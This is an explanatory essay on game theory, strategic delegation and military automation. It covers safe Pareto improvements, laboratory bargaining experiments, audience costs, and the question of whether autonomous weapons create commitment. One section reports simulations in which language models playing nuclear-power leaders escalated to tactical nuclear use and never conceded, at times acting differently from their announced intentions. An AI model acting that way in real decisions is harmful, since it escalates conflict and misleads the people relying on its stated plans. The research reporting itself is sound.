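States that cannot agree on who should yield might still agree to make a clash less damaging. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, propose giving delegates new instructions that leave every side at least as well off as under the original ones, however the delegates would have played. They call this a safe Pareto improvement.

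In one example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert that contains oil, and each leaves the decision to a commission. By default, each commission chooses whether to send an army to claim the desert or to yield it and keep the army for defense. If both countries claim it, they fight a devastating war.

The countries could instead tell their commissions not to raise armies, so each commission would choose only whether to send its country's leader alone to make a claim. If both leaders made claims, the countries would share the benefits peacefully, but the commissions would have to treat the competing claims as if they meant war. The table shows the payoffs, with Aliceland's first.

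| | Original outcome, with armies | What the new instructions tell the commissions to value | What the countries really get |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both claim the desert** | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| **Only Aliceland claims it** | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **Only Bobbesia claims it** | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| **Neither claims it** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same choice as before, so Oesterheld and Conitzer assume they will make it the same way. Whenever the countries would have gone to war, they now get 1 each. No one has to predict how often that would happen for this to be an improvement. For example, in the equilibrium where each commission claims the desert a quarter of the time, war would break out in one case out of 16. Replacing war with a payoff of 1 each raises each country's expected payoff from 0.75 to 1.

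This arrangement depends on the assumption about the commissions. Human negotiators who knew that no war could follow might claim the desert more often, which could leave the other country worse off. Software could suit the arrangement better than human negotiators if its designers could make it act on the altered values.

Each instruction must also depend on the other country giving the same one, because an unarmed Aliceland would get −5 if Bobbesia kept its army. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that programs can provide this protection by playing the new game if the other program is identical and sending the army otherwise. If the default gives each country at least what it could secure for itself, any safe Pareto improvement can be a program equilibrium of this kind.

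As another such improvement, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* that two sides about to fight over territory could instead hold a lottery that gives each the same chance of winning as the war would. If each side had an even chance of winning territory worth 1 and fighting reduced each side's payoff by 0.2, the lottery would raise each side's expected payoff from 0.3 to 0.5. The Center on Long-Term Risk points to single combat as a historical precedent, but says that a discussion of such cases should cover the differences.

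An improvement may need only one side to change its instructions. In another example from Oesterheld and Conitzer, two robots share a resource, and one wastes effort guarding it because the other would steal. If the second robot's owner can bind it not to steal, the first robot no longer needs to guard the resource. That owner also has to adjust the second robot's goals so that its choice between two projects stays the same. Otherwise, the first robot's owner might fear a worse deal on the projects.

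### Why plain chicken is harder

The desert example works because the countries have unused options that make a clash harmless. A game of chicken with only two actions has no such options. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, note that under most earlier kinds of commitment, this game does not allow an improvement that keeps the players' choices intact.

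They get around this by having the players first commit to real actions and payments for each pair of symbolic moves, or tokens, and then choose their tokens. In one version of chicken, a collision costs each player 9, and every other outcome gives the players a combined payoff of 6. If both tokens call for standing firm, the players avoid the collision and receive the combined 6, but together pay an outsider 24. This leaves each with −9, the same as in a collision.

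The payment to the outsider keeps the players as cautious as before, and they gain because the outsider buys the right to it in advance. If each player stands firm one time in six, both do so one time in 36, so the outsider should pay up to two-thirds (24/36) for the right to receive 24 when that happens. The players share this advance payment whatever the outcome.

The scheme assumes that losses can be converted into payments of any size. That may be reasonable for companies, but nobody could pay an outsider the equivalent of a destroyed city. In tests on 50,000 random games of each size from three to nine actions per player, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that side payments made improvements available much more often. Random games don't show how often a real crisis would permit an improvement.

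### Whether each state would adopt an improvement

An improvement that would leave both states better off may still fail if one state expects to do better by refusing it. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) analyzes this choice using programs that can renegotiate. Each program first computes the outcome if both followed their original instructions. If that outcome is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they adopt it. Otherwise, they follow their original instructions.

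If a state is certain that its rival will not punish it for being willing to renegotiate, it loses nothing by using a program that can renegotiate. When the two states' programs propose different improvements, the state gets the original result.

To reduce the risk of disagreement, DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program specify a set of acceptable improvements. Under similar assumptions, they prove that each side can guarantee itself at least the payoff from its worst Pareto-optimal outcome. In a dispute that one side can win outright, that payoff is roughly what a side would get by conceding everything. The guarantee rules out the worst disasters but may still leave a state with very little.

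Limiting the loss from a collision does not necessarily return the states to the no-automation benchmark either. In the game of chicken where each state loses 10 in a collision, a state can guarantee itself −1 by yielding. When both states had the option to install unconditional rules, each had an expected payoff of −0.2. If each lost only 1 in a collision and neither changed its behavior, the expected payoff would be −0.02, which is better than the benchmark of −0.1. But standing firm would then be at least as good as yielding, whatever the rival did. If both states therefore always stood firm, each would get −1.

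Protection from conflict may encourage a state to demand more, which the Center on Long-Term Risk calls moral hazard. A rival may therefore accept an improvement only if it does not lead the other side to increase its demands. That condition can be hard to define. For example, a state might demand 60 percent whether or not its rival takes part, but might have demanded only 50 percent if it had known in advance that the rival would refuse.

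The Center also questions the assumptions behind the guarantee. Verifying how a rival's program would have behaved in circumstances that never arose is harder than checking that the program exists, and a state may be unable to do it. The Center adds that the published procedure offers its fallback too freely, which may invite exploitation, although making the offer conditional should fix this. Promises that a rival can check afterwards would avoid some of the difficulty of verification. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies improvements based on such promises, including promises not to use certain actions. But if a state discovers a breach only after an attack, it may be too late.

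States may also want different improvements. A state that thinks it has a 70 percent chance of winning a war may insist on a lottery with those odds, while its rival will accept only even odds. Sauerberg and Oesterheld find that allowing payments tends to make this choice harder, because each side can ask for a larger share of the gain.

Finally, an early commitment can rule out a later improvement. A patrol boat that fires on every Southern warship and ignores recall orders cannot switch to a lottery when a Southern fleet appears. Its designers would have to include the lottery before the boat sailed, and South would have to know about it.

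## Evidence from experiments, past crises and simulated AI crises

A state choosing a rule has to predict how its rival will react, and most of the theoretical models assume that both states predict correctly. Economists have tested such predictions in laboratory experiments where some people set incentives or make binding commitments and others respond. Political scientists have looked for the effects of commitment in real disputes, and researchers have recently had AI language models play against each other in simulated crises. In one laboratory setting, where the rival's best reply was to ease off, both sides clearly ended up worse off. Elsewhere people often avoided this outcome, for reasons that may not hold for automated rules.

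### People who set incentives for an agent

*Delegation with strategic complements and substitutes* (Potters and Yang, 2019) is the closest test of the model. In the experiment, 180 participants at Tilburg University played a game between two pairs, each with a principal and an agent. Each agent chose a number, and the two numbers together determined what the principals earned. The numbers were strategic substitutes in five sessions and strategic complements in five others.

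Each principal set a weight λ between 0 and 2, and that principal's agent then earned

λ × (own principal's earnings) + (1 − λ) × (other principal's earnings).

With a weight of 1, the agent wanted what the principal wanted. A higher weight made the agent tough, because the agent gained when the other principal lost. A lower weight made the agent soft. All four players saw both weights before the agents chose. Each principal kept the same weight for three rounds, then got a new agent and could change it.

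| | Substitutes | Complements |
|---|---|---|
| **Weight that theory predicts** | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| **Average weight chosen** | 1.38 | 1.19 |
| **Share of weights above 1** | 74% | 60% |
| **Principal's predicted earnings without delegation** | 73.5 | 44.4 |
| **Principal's predicted earnings with delegation** | 67.2 | 67.2 |
| **Principal's actual earnings** | 64.5 | 44.6 |

With substitutes, principals made their agents tough, the agents acted accordingly, and each principal earned 12 percent less than theory predicts they would have earned without delegation. The most common weight was the maximum of 2, which makes an agent care only about the gap between the two principals' earnings.

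Potters and Yang calculated the figure of 73.5 and did not run a treatment without delegation. However, in 28 observations, all from one session, both principals chose a weight of 1, which is equivalent to not delegating. If both agents had made the average choice from those rounds, each principal would have earned about 77, so the calculated benchmark does not seem to exaggerate the loss.

With complements, soft incentives would in theory have raised each principal's earnings from 44.4 to 67.2. But principals chose tough weights more often than soft ones, and the average weight was above 1 in all five sessions. They earned about what theory predicts they would have earned without delegation.

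The agents' behavior explains part of this. They cooperated more than their incentives called for, which gave principals a reason to push them toward less cooperation. When Potters and Yang recalculated the best weight from the agents' actual responses, it was 1.10 instead of 0.6.

This result makes the graded-pressure game less reassuring. In that game, a state whose rival pressed back did best with a rule softer than its own judgment, but people facing the equivalent choice mostly leaned towards toughness. If they were correcting for their agents' generosity, they would have no reason to do so with software that follows its objective exactly. If they simply preferred to be tough, two governments might do the same in a spiral, where tough rules do great damage. The experiment cannot fully separate these motives, although the average weight of 1.19 was somewhat higher than the agents' generosity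 would justify.

Toughness may also have reduced principals' earnings with complements. In 40 observations where both principals chose a weight of 1, the agents' average choice would have earned each principal about 50, compared with an overall average of 44.6. The evidence is weak because the principals chose those weights themselves and the observations come from only three sessions.

Data on executive pay are consistent with the experiment. Potters and Yang describe a 2006 study by Simi Kedia, which found that pay depends less on profits and more on sales in industries where firms' choices are substitutes. Matthew Bloomfield found in 2018 that revenue bonuses are more common in concentrated industries where firms compete in quantities, but only after a rule required companies to disclose executive pay. That timing fits the theory, since rivals have no reason to retreat in response to a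 bonus they cannot see. Potters and Yang consider the field evidence less convincing for industries where firms compete in prices.

### Managers who refuse to make room

An earlier experiment found little sign of the loss that Fershtman and Judd predicted. In *Strategic Delegation in Experimental Markets* (Huck, Müller and Normann, 2000), the owners of two competing firms could pay their managers for profit alone or add a sales bonus, and they rarely chose the bonus.

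Huck and colleagues consider the owners' choice rational because managers did not behave as theory predicted when only one of them had a bonus. Potters and Yang explain that managers without a bonus punished those who had one, which removed the advantage of being aggressive. They saw similar punishment in their own substitutes sessions, but too little to make tough incentives clearly unprofitable.

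Punishment of this kind can cost the manager who inflicts it little. In the earlier example of two firms, suppose only one owner rewards sales and the rival keeps making 5 units instead of cutting back. The rival then earns 12.5 instead of 14.1, a loss of 1.6. The aggressive firm earns 18.75 instead of 28.1, a loss of more than 9 that leaves it below the 25 it earned before.

South's captains might respond to Northern patrol boats with the same stubbornness. The boats leave North worse off than its benchmark if South defies them more than half the time. If North expected this, it would not install them. But if North wrongly expected South to give way, the result would be a battle rather than lower profits. The stubbornness that protected the owners in the experiment could therefore be disastrous in a crisis.

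Later market experiments gave mixed results. According to Potters and Yang, Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues found in 2016 that owners did induce more aggressive behavior by paying managers more when competitors earned less. *Strategic delegation in experimental duopolies with endogenous incentive contracts*, by contrast, reports that output did not respond to the type of contract or its terms. It suggests that theorists have neglected fairness, since people may reject or work against a reward they find unfair. Software has no feelings about whether its objective is fair, so human managers are a doubtful guide to how automated rules would behave.

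### Delegates and binding commitments in bargaining

Bargaining experiments often use the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a division of some money and a responder accepts or rejects it. *Strategic Delegation* (Fershtman and Gneezy, 2001) added delegates to this game and found that proposers who used one got a larger share, whether or not they had to. The proposers were not using their delegates as a commitment, so delegation must also have worked in some other way.

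Fershtman and Gneezy found that visibility mattered for responders. Unobserved delegation reduced the responder's share because others expected the delegate to accept worse offers, whereas theory suggests that a hidden delegate would merely fail to help. An automated system whose instructions the rival cannot see might similarly invite pressure if the rival assumes that it is programmed to yield.

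These results support the claim that one side can gain from a visible delegate. The experiment did not test whether both sides can lose, because, as Chlaß and Miettinen point out, it did not let both sides bind themselves at the same time and risk an impasse.

Chlaß and Miettinen tested that risk with 288 participants in Jena. A proposer and a responder divided 12 euros. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 and the responder nothing. One group played the ordinary ultimatum game. In another, the responder could first announce a minimum share and become unable to accept less. In the third, both players could bind themselves this way simultaneously. Each person played 16 rounds, each with a new partner.

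When both players could commit, their commitments converged on an equal split. By the end, almost everyone demanded 5 or 6 euros, and nearly every pair reached a deal. In the final round, agreement was about 26 percentage points more likely than in the ordinary game. Responders earned over two euros more than in the ordinary game and proposers earned about the same, so letting both sides commit did not leave both worse off.

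Responders did not use their full power even when they alone could commit. Theory predicts that they would demand 10 euros and leave the proposer 2, the same amount the proposer would get from an impasse, but no responder did so. Most demanded about half, and the two players' average earnings were almost equal. Chlaß and Miettinen think that reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity best explain this. A responder who leaves the proposer a fair choice can expect fair treatment, and a modest demand gives the proposer little reason for spite.

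The experiment does not refute Ellingsen and Miettinen's pessimistic result, which depends on commitments that can fail and cost something to make. In Jena, commitments were free and always held, and theory already allowed efficient agreement under these conditions. The experiment showed that participants did reach efficient agreement, and that they settled on the division many of them would consider fair.

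The players also needed practice to reach agreement. When both could commit, the chance of agreement rose by about two percentage points a round, which implies that roughly three pairs in ten failed to agree at the start. Two governments in a grave crisis would not get 15 practice rounds. They might also have no equal division to settle on, as when only one navy can control a strait.

People may overlook the danger that the other side will also commit. Chlaß and Miettinen describe a 2024 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which responders chose both a minimum offer and a penalty for accepting less. Their commitments did not change with information about the proposer's commitment, so the risk of impasse did not restrain them. Many chose penalties low enough that backing down would still be worthwhile, an option a government gives up if it installs a rule it cannot override.

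### Countries whose leaders pay for backing down

Real crises have no treatment groups, so researchers have to infer the effects of commitment from a model. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco, 2018) studied 179 pairs of countries over the period from 1993 to 2007. It estimated each country's audience costs, the penalties for backing down, from the country's behavior, whereas earlier researchers had usually assumed that these costs are higher in democracies.

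In Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco's model, each country chooses every month between a peaceful action, a crisis action such as a threat, and an act of war. Either country can escalate on its own. A country incurs the audience cost if it de-escalates while its opponent keeps up or increases the pressure. Both countries look ahead, so a leader may accept this cost now in return for a lasting peace. The researchers found the audience costs that best fitted 180 months of recorded actions, then calculated how each pair's behavior would change if those costs rose slightly.

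The table shows the effects of raising one country's costs. It counts each pair twice, once from each country's side.

| Effect of raising one country's audience costs | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| **That country starts disputes more often** | 81% |
| **That country backs down less often** | 78% |
| **Its opponent backs down more often** | 75% |
| **Its opponent starts disputes less often** | 84% |
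| **The pair spends more time at peace** | 65% |

The first three effects fit Schelling's argument. Yet peace also becomes more likely in most cases, because opponents avoid starting disputes with a country that will not back down. If both countries' costs rise together, the model predicts more peace in 80 percent of pairs.

This is the strongest evidence against the expectation that commitment on both sides leads to more fighting. It points to disputes that never begin, which the game in the strait leaves out because it starts with the warships already in the channel. In the game of chicken where each state loses 10 in a collision, the option to install rules doubled each state's expected loss per crisis. If a period without a crisis is worth 0, automation that prevented more than half of all crises would still benefit both states.

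Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco measure whether countries stay at peace, which doesn't show whether they are better off. A country may stay at peace because it no longer dares to challenge an unfair arrangement. Their calculations also describe small changes from current conditions, and nobody observed the same countries with higher audience costs. Even within the model, raising both countries' audience costs makes peace less likely in a fifth of pairs.

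An automated rule resembles a high audience cost in that both discourage retreat and can deter an opponent. They differ most when deterrence fails. A leader with high audience costs can still retreat and accept the penalty, and in the model, two countries that retreat together incur no penalty. In the data, about 72 percent of crisis months were followed by peace the next month. Two fleets of patrol boats that do not respond to recall orders could not retreat together, so a large, irrevocable increase in commitment might have a very different effect from the small increase in the calculations.

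Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco also find that democracies with long-standing rivals, such as South Korea, Israel and India, tend to have lower audience costs than other democracies. They suggest that voters give these leaders more freedom to avoid a costly war. These governments also have the most reason to consider automated responses, which would take that freedom away.

### Language models in simulated crises

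In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 crisis games. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

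At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved conceding something, even when it was losing. After one side made a nuclear threat or attack, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time. In terms of the graded-pressure game, these players mostly pressed back, so a state that installed a tough rule to make such an opponent retreat would usually fail.

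Payne also argues that when both sides find each other's threats credible, conflict may speed up. The evidence is thin, since it comes from one game per model, played against a copy of itself. Claude and GPT-5.2 both had high credibility in these games, but Claude's game ended in seven turns, while GPT-5.2's lasted all 40 without going beyond nuclear signaling. Gemini's copies had low credibility and turned to nuclear moves at once. The three games also used different scenarios, so the effect of credibility is hard to isolate.

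The effect of deadlines has more support. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a time limit and lost all four it played against other models. With a deadline, it won six of eight, and its typical peak of escalation rose from nuclear posturing to a level above threatening a strategic strike. Twice, Gemini's recorded reasoning referred to GPT-5.2's earlier restraint just before GPT-5.2 launched a devastating attack. A rival that had watched an AI system for years in slow disputes might be equally wrong about how the system would act with an hour to decide. Such a system could not serve as a visible rule, because the rival would know it existed but not what it would do.

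Payne's simulation also included accidents, which sometimes replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one. Only that player knew the action was accidental. At least one accident occurred in 86 percent of the games. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times after an accident raised the level of escalation it had chosen.

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) used a much simpler game. In each period the players chose at the same time whether to attack or do nothing, and the first attack ended the game. The payoffs were ranked as in a prisoner's dilemma. Chupilkin ran 320 games with GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini, changing one feature of the basic game at a time.

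| Version of the game | Games that ended in war | Wars with more than one attacker |
|---|---|---|
| **Two players, unknown number of periods** | 65% | 52% |
| **Same, with public messages** | 42.5% | 21% |
| **Same, with three players** | 81.3% | 78% |
| **Same, with a known end after ten periods** | 100% | 65% |

In the basic version, 51 of the 52 wars began in the first period. An attack ended the game, so the victim could not retaliate, which makes the game more like a disarming first strike than a series of border raids. Outcomes were worse when the game had a known end, as theory predicts, because many of the models reasoned backwards from the last period and concluded that they should attack at the start.

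Messages helped prevent wars, although they were not binding. Some GPT-5 players proposed that anyone planning to attack should announce it one period ahead. But in most of the wars that still occurred, one player attacked while the other was holding back.

How often the games led to war depended heavily on the model. GPT-5 went to war in 96 percent of its games and Sonnet in 33 percent, and Sonnet never did so in the basic version. A state that picked one of these models would also be choosing how tough to be, perhaps without meaning to. Yet Sonnet went to war in every game where it knew when play would end, so its restraint, like GPT-5.2's, depended on the setting.

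OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since replaced these models with newer ones, which may behave differently. Neither experiment measures how automation changes the outcome of a crisis, a limitation that testing newer models would not remove. Payne's games always had a winner, so they could not show both sides losing, and human players might have attacked just as often in Chupilkin's game. Payne does cite a 2024 comparison by Lamparth and colleagues, in which language models acted much more aggressively than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. That supports the worry that automation could make a crisis worse. But no state in these studies decided whether to use an automated player, so the studies provide little evidence about why two states would both do so.

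### People who hand decisions to software

Experiments in which people choose software to act for them come closer to the delegation stage. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of them, and many of the results are encouraging. People bargained more fairly when they acted through an agent they had programmed. In another game, group members had to contribute enough to reach a shared target or risk losing money. Groups whose members used software agents reached the target more often.

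Han and colleagues suggest that delegation works here as a commitment. People who fix a strategy in advance cannot abandon it in anger at what others do, and participants kept aiming for the target even when they could revise the program between games. But members of a group with a common target all gain when it is met, while North and South each want the other to yield. A commitment that protects cooperation in a group could therefore keep two rivals heading towards conflict. Most participants said afterwards that they would rather play the game themselves than delegate, perhaps because the gains were so unequal.

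Han and colleagues report that people who delegate are more likely to want dishonest behavior from their agents, especially when they don't have to ask for it explicitly. A government might likewise approve a vaguely worded objective that leads its system to take risks no minister would order.

People also treat machines differently from other people. A review of more than 160 experiments, cited by Han and colleagues, found that people act more rationally and selfishly against computer players, and may learn to exploit them. This could make soft rules less effective, because a rival may take advantage of a machine's restraint instead of returning it. It could also make tough rules more tempting. According to Payne, 2025 survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because they reduce human control. The managers in the market experiment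 punished aggressive rivals even when it hurt them too. If South's captains would likewise defy a human commander but calculate coolly against a machine, they will keep out of the channel, and North will have the incentive to automate that the market experiment seemed to remove.

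## Whether military automation meets the model's conditions

The model predicts that both states end up worse off if they automate to commit themselves to a response, each can see the other's automated rule, nobody can override the rules in time, and each state eases off when the other presses harder. As of late 2026, there is little evidence that states automate to commit themselves, and the other three conditions hold only for some weapons and some crises. States also automate for reasons unrelated to commitment, and one of these, the fear of falling behind, can leave both sides worse off in a different way.

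### Whether states automate to gain commitment

Scholars have given the clearest descriptions of automation as commitment. Schwartz and Horowitz argued that it could work for nuclear threats, and Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, worked out a conventional version. American soldiers near South Korea's northern border act as a tripwire. They are too few to stop an invasion, but their deaths would make it very hard for a president to stay out of the war. Voters would not react the same way to the loss of robots, so replacing the soldiers with robots would make the American promise to defend South Korea less believable.

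Leys suggests that the United States could restore the promise with a "doomsday device" approach, programming the robots to strike North Korean targets once enough troops had crossed the border. The robots would also cut contact with their commanders as soon as a strike was triggered, to convince South Korea that nobody would call them off. Leys warns that a computer glitch or a large military exercise could then start a war.

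These robots closely resemble the patrol boats in the strait, but they exist only in a scenario. The same scenario also shows that automation can weaken a commitment if it removes the people whose deaths would have forced a government to act.

Governments mostly give other reasons for automating:

- **Speed.** The US Navy's Phalanx guns can fire at incoming missiles automatically, because a crew member's approval might come too late.
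- **Lost communications.** The Pentagon's research agency has funded drones that can find and attack targets with one operator in the area or none, in case an enemy destroys the satellites and cables that carry orders. Perimeter answered a similar fear about the Soviet leadership.
- **Cost and casualties.** The United States lost no pilots in 568 drone strikes between 2002 and 2015, as Sterbenz and Trager (2019), in *Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats*, point out.
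- **Distrust of officers.** Hiebert, in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, describes research at Georgetown University on thousands of Chinese military procurement requests. The researchers suggest that China's leaders are automating partly because they no longer trust their senior officers.
- **Fear of falling behind.** Robert Work, then US deputy defense secretary, said in 2016 that the United States would not give machines lethal authority except where events moved faster than people could react. But he added that it might face a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are" and would then have to decide how to compete.

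Two questions help to separate commitment from the other motives. The answers in the table follow from what each motive is for.

| Motive | Would the state want the rule if its rival could not see it? | Would the state accept a recall switch? |
|---|---|---|
| **Commitment** | No | No |
| **Speed** | Yes | Yes, if it caused no delay |
| **Lost communications** | Yes, to keep fighting; no, if the aim is only to deter | Yes, for as long as orders can get through |
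| **Cost and casualties** | Yes | Yes |
| **Distrust of officers** | Yes | Yes, if the leaders held it |
| **Fear of falling behind** | Yes | Yes, if it caused no delay |

By this test, most governments do not seem to want commitment. They keep the details of their systems secret and insist that people remain in charge. Britain's defense ministry called its experimental Taranis drone "fully autonomous", but also said that its weapons would always be under human control (Altmann and Sauer, 2017, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*). A state seeking commitment would want its rival to believe that people were not in control. Such statements may be meant for voters and lawyers, though, and a government could tell its rival something else in private.

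A state can also commit itself without meaning to. If North stops requiring human approval because missiles move too fast, and South learns of it, South's captains have the same reason to keep out of the channel as if North had intended the commitment. The state's motive still determines how tough a rule the state will want and what might persuade it to give up the rule.

### How fear of falling behind can hurt both sides

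In an invented example, North and South have identical boats and decide only whether an officer must approve each shot. A collision or false alarm may start a fight that neither government wanted. Each fight does 20 units of harm to the winner and 100 to the loser. Boats that don't wait for approval win nine out of ten fights against boats that do. If both sides follow the same rule, each wins half the fights.

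| | Chance of a fight | North's payoff | South's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both keep human approval** | 2% | −1.20 | −1.20 |
| **Only North removes it** | 3% | −0.84 | −2.76 |
| **Both remove it** | 4% | −2.40 | −2.40 |

The four payoffs are ordered as in a prisoner's dilemma. If both states remove human approval, each loses twice as much as it would if both kept it.

Neither side retreats in this example. North gains from automating because its boats win more fights, so it would gain just as much if it kept the change secret. Both states end up worse off because fights become more frequent. If the chance of a fight stayed at 2 percent, the two automated fleets' advantages would cancel out, and each state would still get −1.20.

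The remedies also differ. Unlike a state seeking commitment, one that fears falling behind could accept a recall switch. But it cannot safely be the only one to keep human approval, so it needs a limit that binds both sides and that each can check. It could also make speed less decisive. If slower boats were tough enough to win half their fights, removing approval would lower North's payoff from −1.20 to −1.80, because North would gain no advantage and fight more often. Keeping the fleets farther apart would also help, because accidents would be less likely to turn into fights.

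Dutch defense minister Ruben Brekelmans said at the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in A Coruña in February 2026, that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma" in which they want to put responsible restrictions in place but do not want to limit themselves relative to their adversaries (Waldersee, 2026, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, Reuters). He added that how fast Russia and China were moving made it urgent both to develop military AI and to work on its responsible use.

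This describes a fear of falling behind, and it covers military AI in general, not just crisis decisions. Brekelmans said that a state would suffer by being the only one with restrictions, but did not say whether a state would gain by dropping them while its rival kept them, which leaves one of the four payoffs open. If a state would not gain, the game is a trust dilemma, like the one *The Manhattan Trap* described for superintelligence.

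Suppose instead that the chance of a fight is 5 percent when one state removes approval and 6 percent when both do. A state that removes approval alone gets −1.40, which is worse than the −1.20 it would get if both kept it. But if its rival has removed approval, the state gets −3.60 by removing it too and −4.60 by keeping it. Each would therefore keep its officers in charge if it trusted the other to do so. Work's remarks fit this version better, since he presented American restraint as the starting point and a rival's behavior as the reason to abandon it. Reassurance could then be enough to keep both states from removing approval, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it would not be.

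### Whether a rival can see the rule

Altmann and Sauer give the strongest argument that automation is not visible to a rival. An autonomous weapon can look exactly like a remotely controlled one. The difference lies in the software and may amount to a single checkbox on an operator's screen, so counting or measuring weapons would not reveal it. No state would let a rival inspect the software that runs its weapons, and a state that did could change the software back within minutes of the inspection.

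States display some of their military machines publicly, as China did in July 2025 when state television broadcast a video of armed robotic dogs in combat drills. Foreign militaries also learn something about a weapon when it performs well in a war. But a rival cannot tell from either whether a soldier has to approve each shot, or what the machine will do if its orders stop arriving.

Designers also have a reason to make their systems hard to predict. Leys argues that a perfectly predictable weapon would be vulnerable to a more adaptable enemy. The patrol boats gain their advantage in the strait because South knows exactly what they will do, but in a battle that knowledge would help South sink them. A state might solve this by announcing the line that no Southern ship may cross while keeping the boats' tactics secret. It would still have to persuade South that no official could suspend the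 rule.

The premise is therefore most plausible for simple, fixed defenses with a public boundary, and least plausible for adaptive software. If rivals cannot see each other's rules, they lose the motive to race to commit, but they could still collide.

### Whether anyone can override it in time

During an engagement, people often cannot or do not switch off an automated system. Altmann and Sauer expect swarms of small drones to react to each other within a split second, while people would need up to several minutes to think. Other systems may leave people enough time but no way to communicate with them. An example is the American CAPTOR, a torpedo in a capsule that waits underwater until it recognizes the sound of an enemy ship. Operators may also have a switch but not use it. Leys cites the Patriot air-defense missiles that hit friendly forces in the Iraq War, whose operators had learned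 to trust the software when threats came too fast for human judgment.

Militaries have their own reasons to keep people involved, since a fast system that goes wrong may destroy friendly forces before anyone can stop it. Activists say that drones able to choose and strike targets on their own have already appeared in some conflict zones, but they have not been widely deployed, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The US government has nonetheless resisted one outside limit. Hiebert describes how the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic in early 2026 and then banned it from military contracts, after the AI company refused to license its models for fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass domestic surveillance.

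The strait game ended when the boats fired, but a real government that loses control of an engagement can usually still decide what to do next in the crisis. Automation may even give governments an excuse to stop. In one of Leys's scenarios, a Russian air-defense battery shoots down a Turkish aircraft, and Russia says the targeting software may have malfunctioned. Nobody can check this, but the United States, which does not want to fight Russia over the incident, can treat the claim as a reason to call for inspections instead of air strikes. Leys adds that leaders might still hold the weapon's owner responsible, to protect their own credibility.

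The loss of a machine also provokes less anger than the loss of a person. There was a public outcry when Iran detained ten American sailors in January 2016, but only a muted reaction when China seized a US Navy underwater drone that December. Leys concludes that autonomous patrols may make confrontations over disputed territory more frequent but less dangerous.

If nobody can call off a weapon, however, the state may be unable to offer peace. Leys imagines a war in the South China Sea that destroys both sides' satellites. Before losing contact, the United States sends a few attack submersibles with orders to sink any Chinese warship they meet. Two weeks later the two governments agree to a ceasefire, but a submersible that has not received word of it sinks a cruiser. The Americans have to admit they cannot recall the rest, and China breaks off the talks.

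Schelling observed that a threat works only if the other side also believes it will be safe if it complies, and the basic model assumes this belief. In the strait, South's captains yielded to the boats because yielding gave South 1 and fighting gave it 0. Suppose the boats might attack ships that had already turned for home, leaving South with −1. South would then yield only if it thought the chance of such an attack was below one half. A rule that nobody can stop makes the threat more believable, but it also makes it harder for the other side to believe that complying is safe.

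### Whether the rival eases off

Altmann and Sauer describe a crisis in which neither side can safely ease off, because their swarms are close together and either could destroy the other by striking first. The control software has to respond at once to any sign of an attack, even if it is only sunlight that looks like a rocket flame. During the Cold War, American and Soviet warning systems also mistook sunlight for missiles, and once a training tape for an attack, but people had between ten minutes and several hours to discover the error. Altmann and Sauer add that cheap, expendable swarms also make a deliberate surprise attack more attractive, because they are hard to defend against and put no soldiers at risk.

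The interaction between two hostile swarms has been compared with the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs reacting to each other helped cause a sudden collapse in American share prices. Automatic circuit breakers limited the damage by suspending trading, but no authority could halt the swarms in the same way.

In terms of the graded-pressure game, these are strategic complements, so states seeking commitment would favor soft rules. If states install fast and aggressive systems anyway, they are more likely doing so for speed or out of fear of falling behind. Altmann and Sauer limit their argument to crises in which both sides have such weapons.

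*Algorithmic Stability*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, objects that nobody has properly tested these fears. It says the literature relies on scenarios, reviews and illustrative wargames, and often overlooks the possibility that better information will calm a crisis. It also argues that software trained on past events would treat war as improbable, since wars are rare. That argument applies better to a system that estimates the chance of war than to one that must decide within a second whether a flash is a rocket.

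The CSIS researchers ran their own test in 2023. In two exercises, 29 players with at least ten years of experience in national security led a fictional nuclear power whose rival was threatening its ally. One group received an estimate of how far the rival had adopted AI, while the other learned that this was unknown. Each player then chose three responses from a list of 24 that included diplomatic, economic and military measures.

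The two groups' choices did not differ significantly. In both, more than 60 percent of players combined several kinds of response, and nobody relied on military force alone. Players made more effort to contact the rival government if they did not know how advanced its AI was. Those who did know worried that the rival's automated warning system might mistake extra surveillance flights for preparations to attack.

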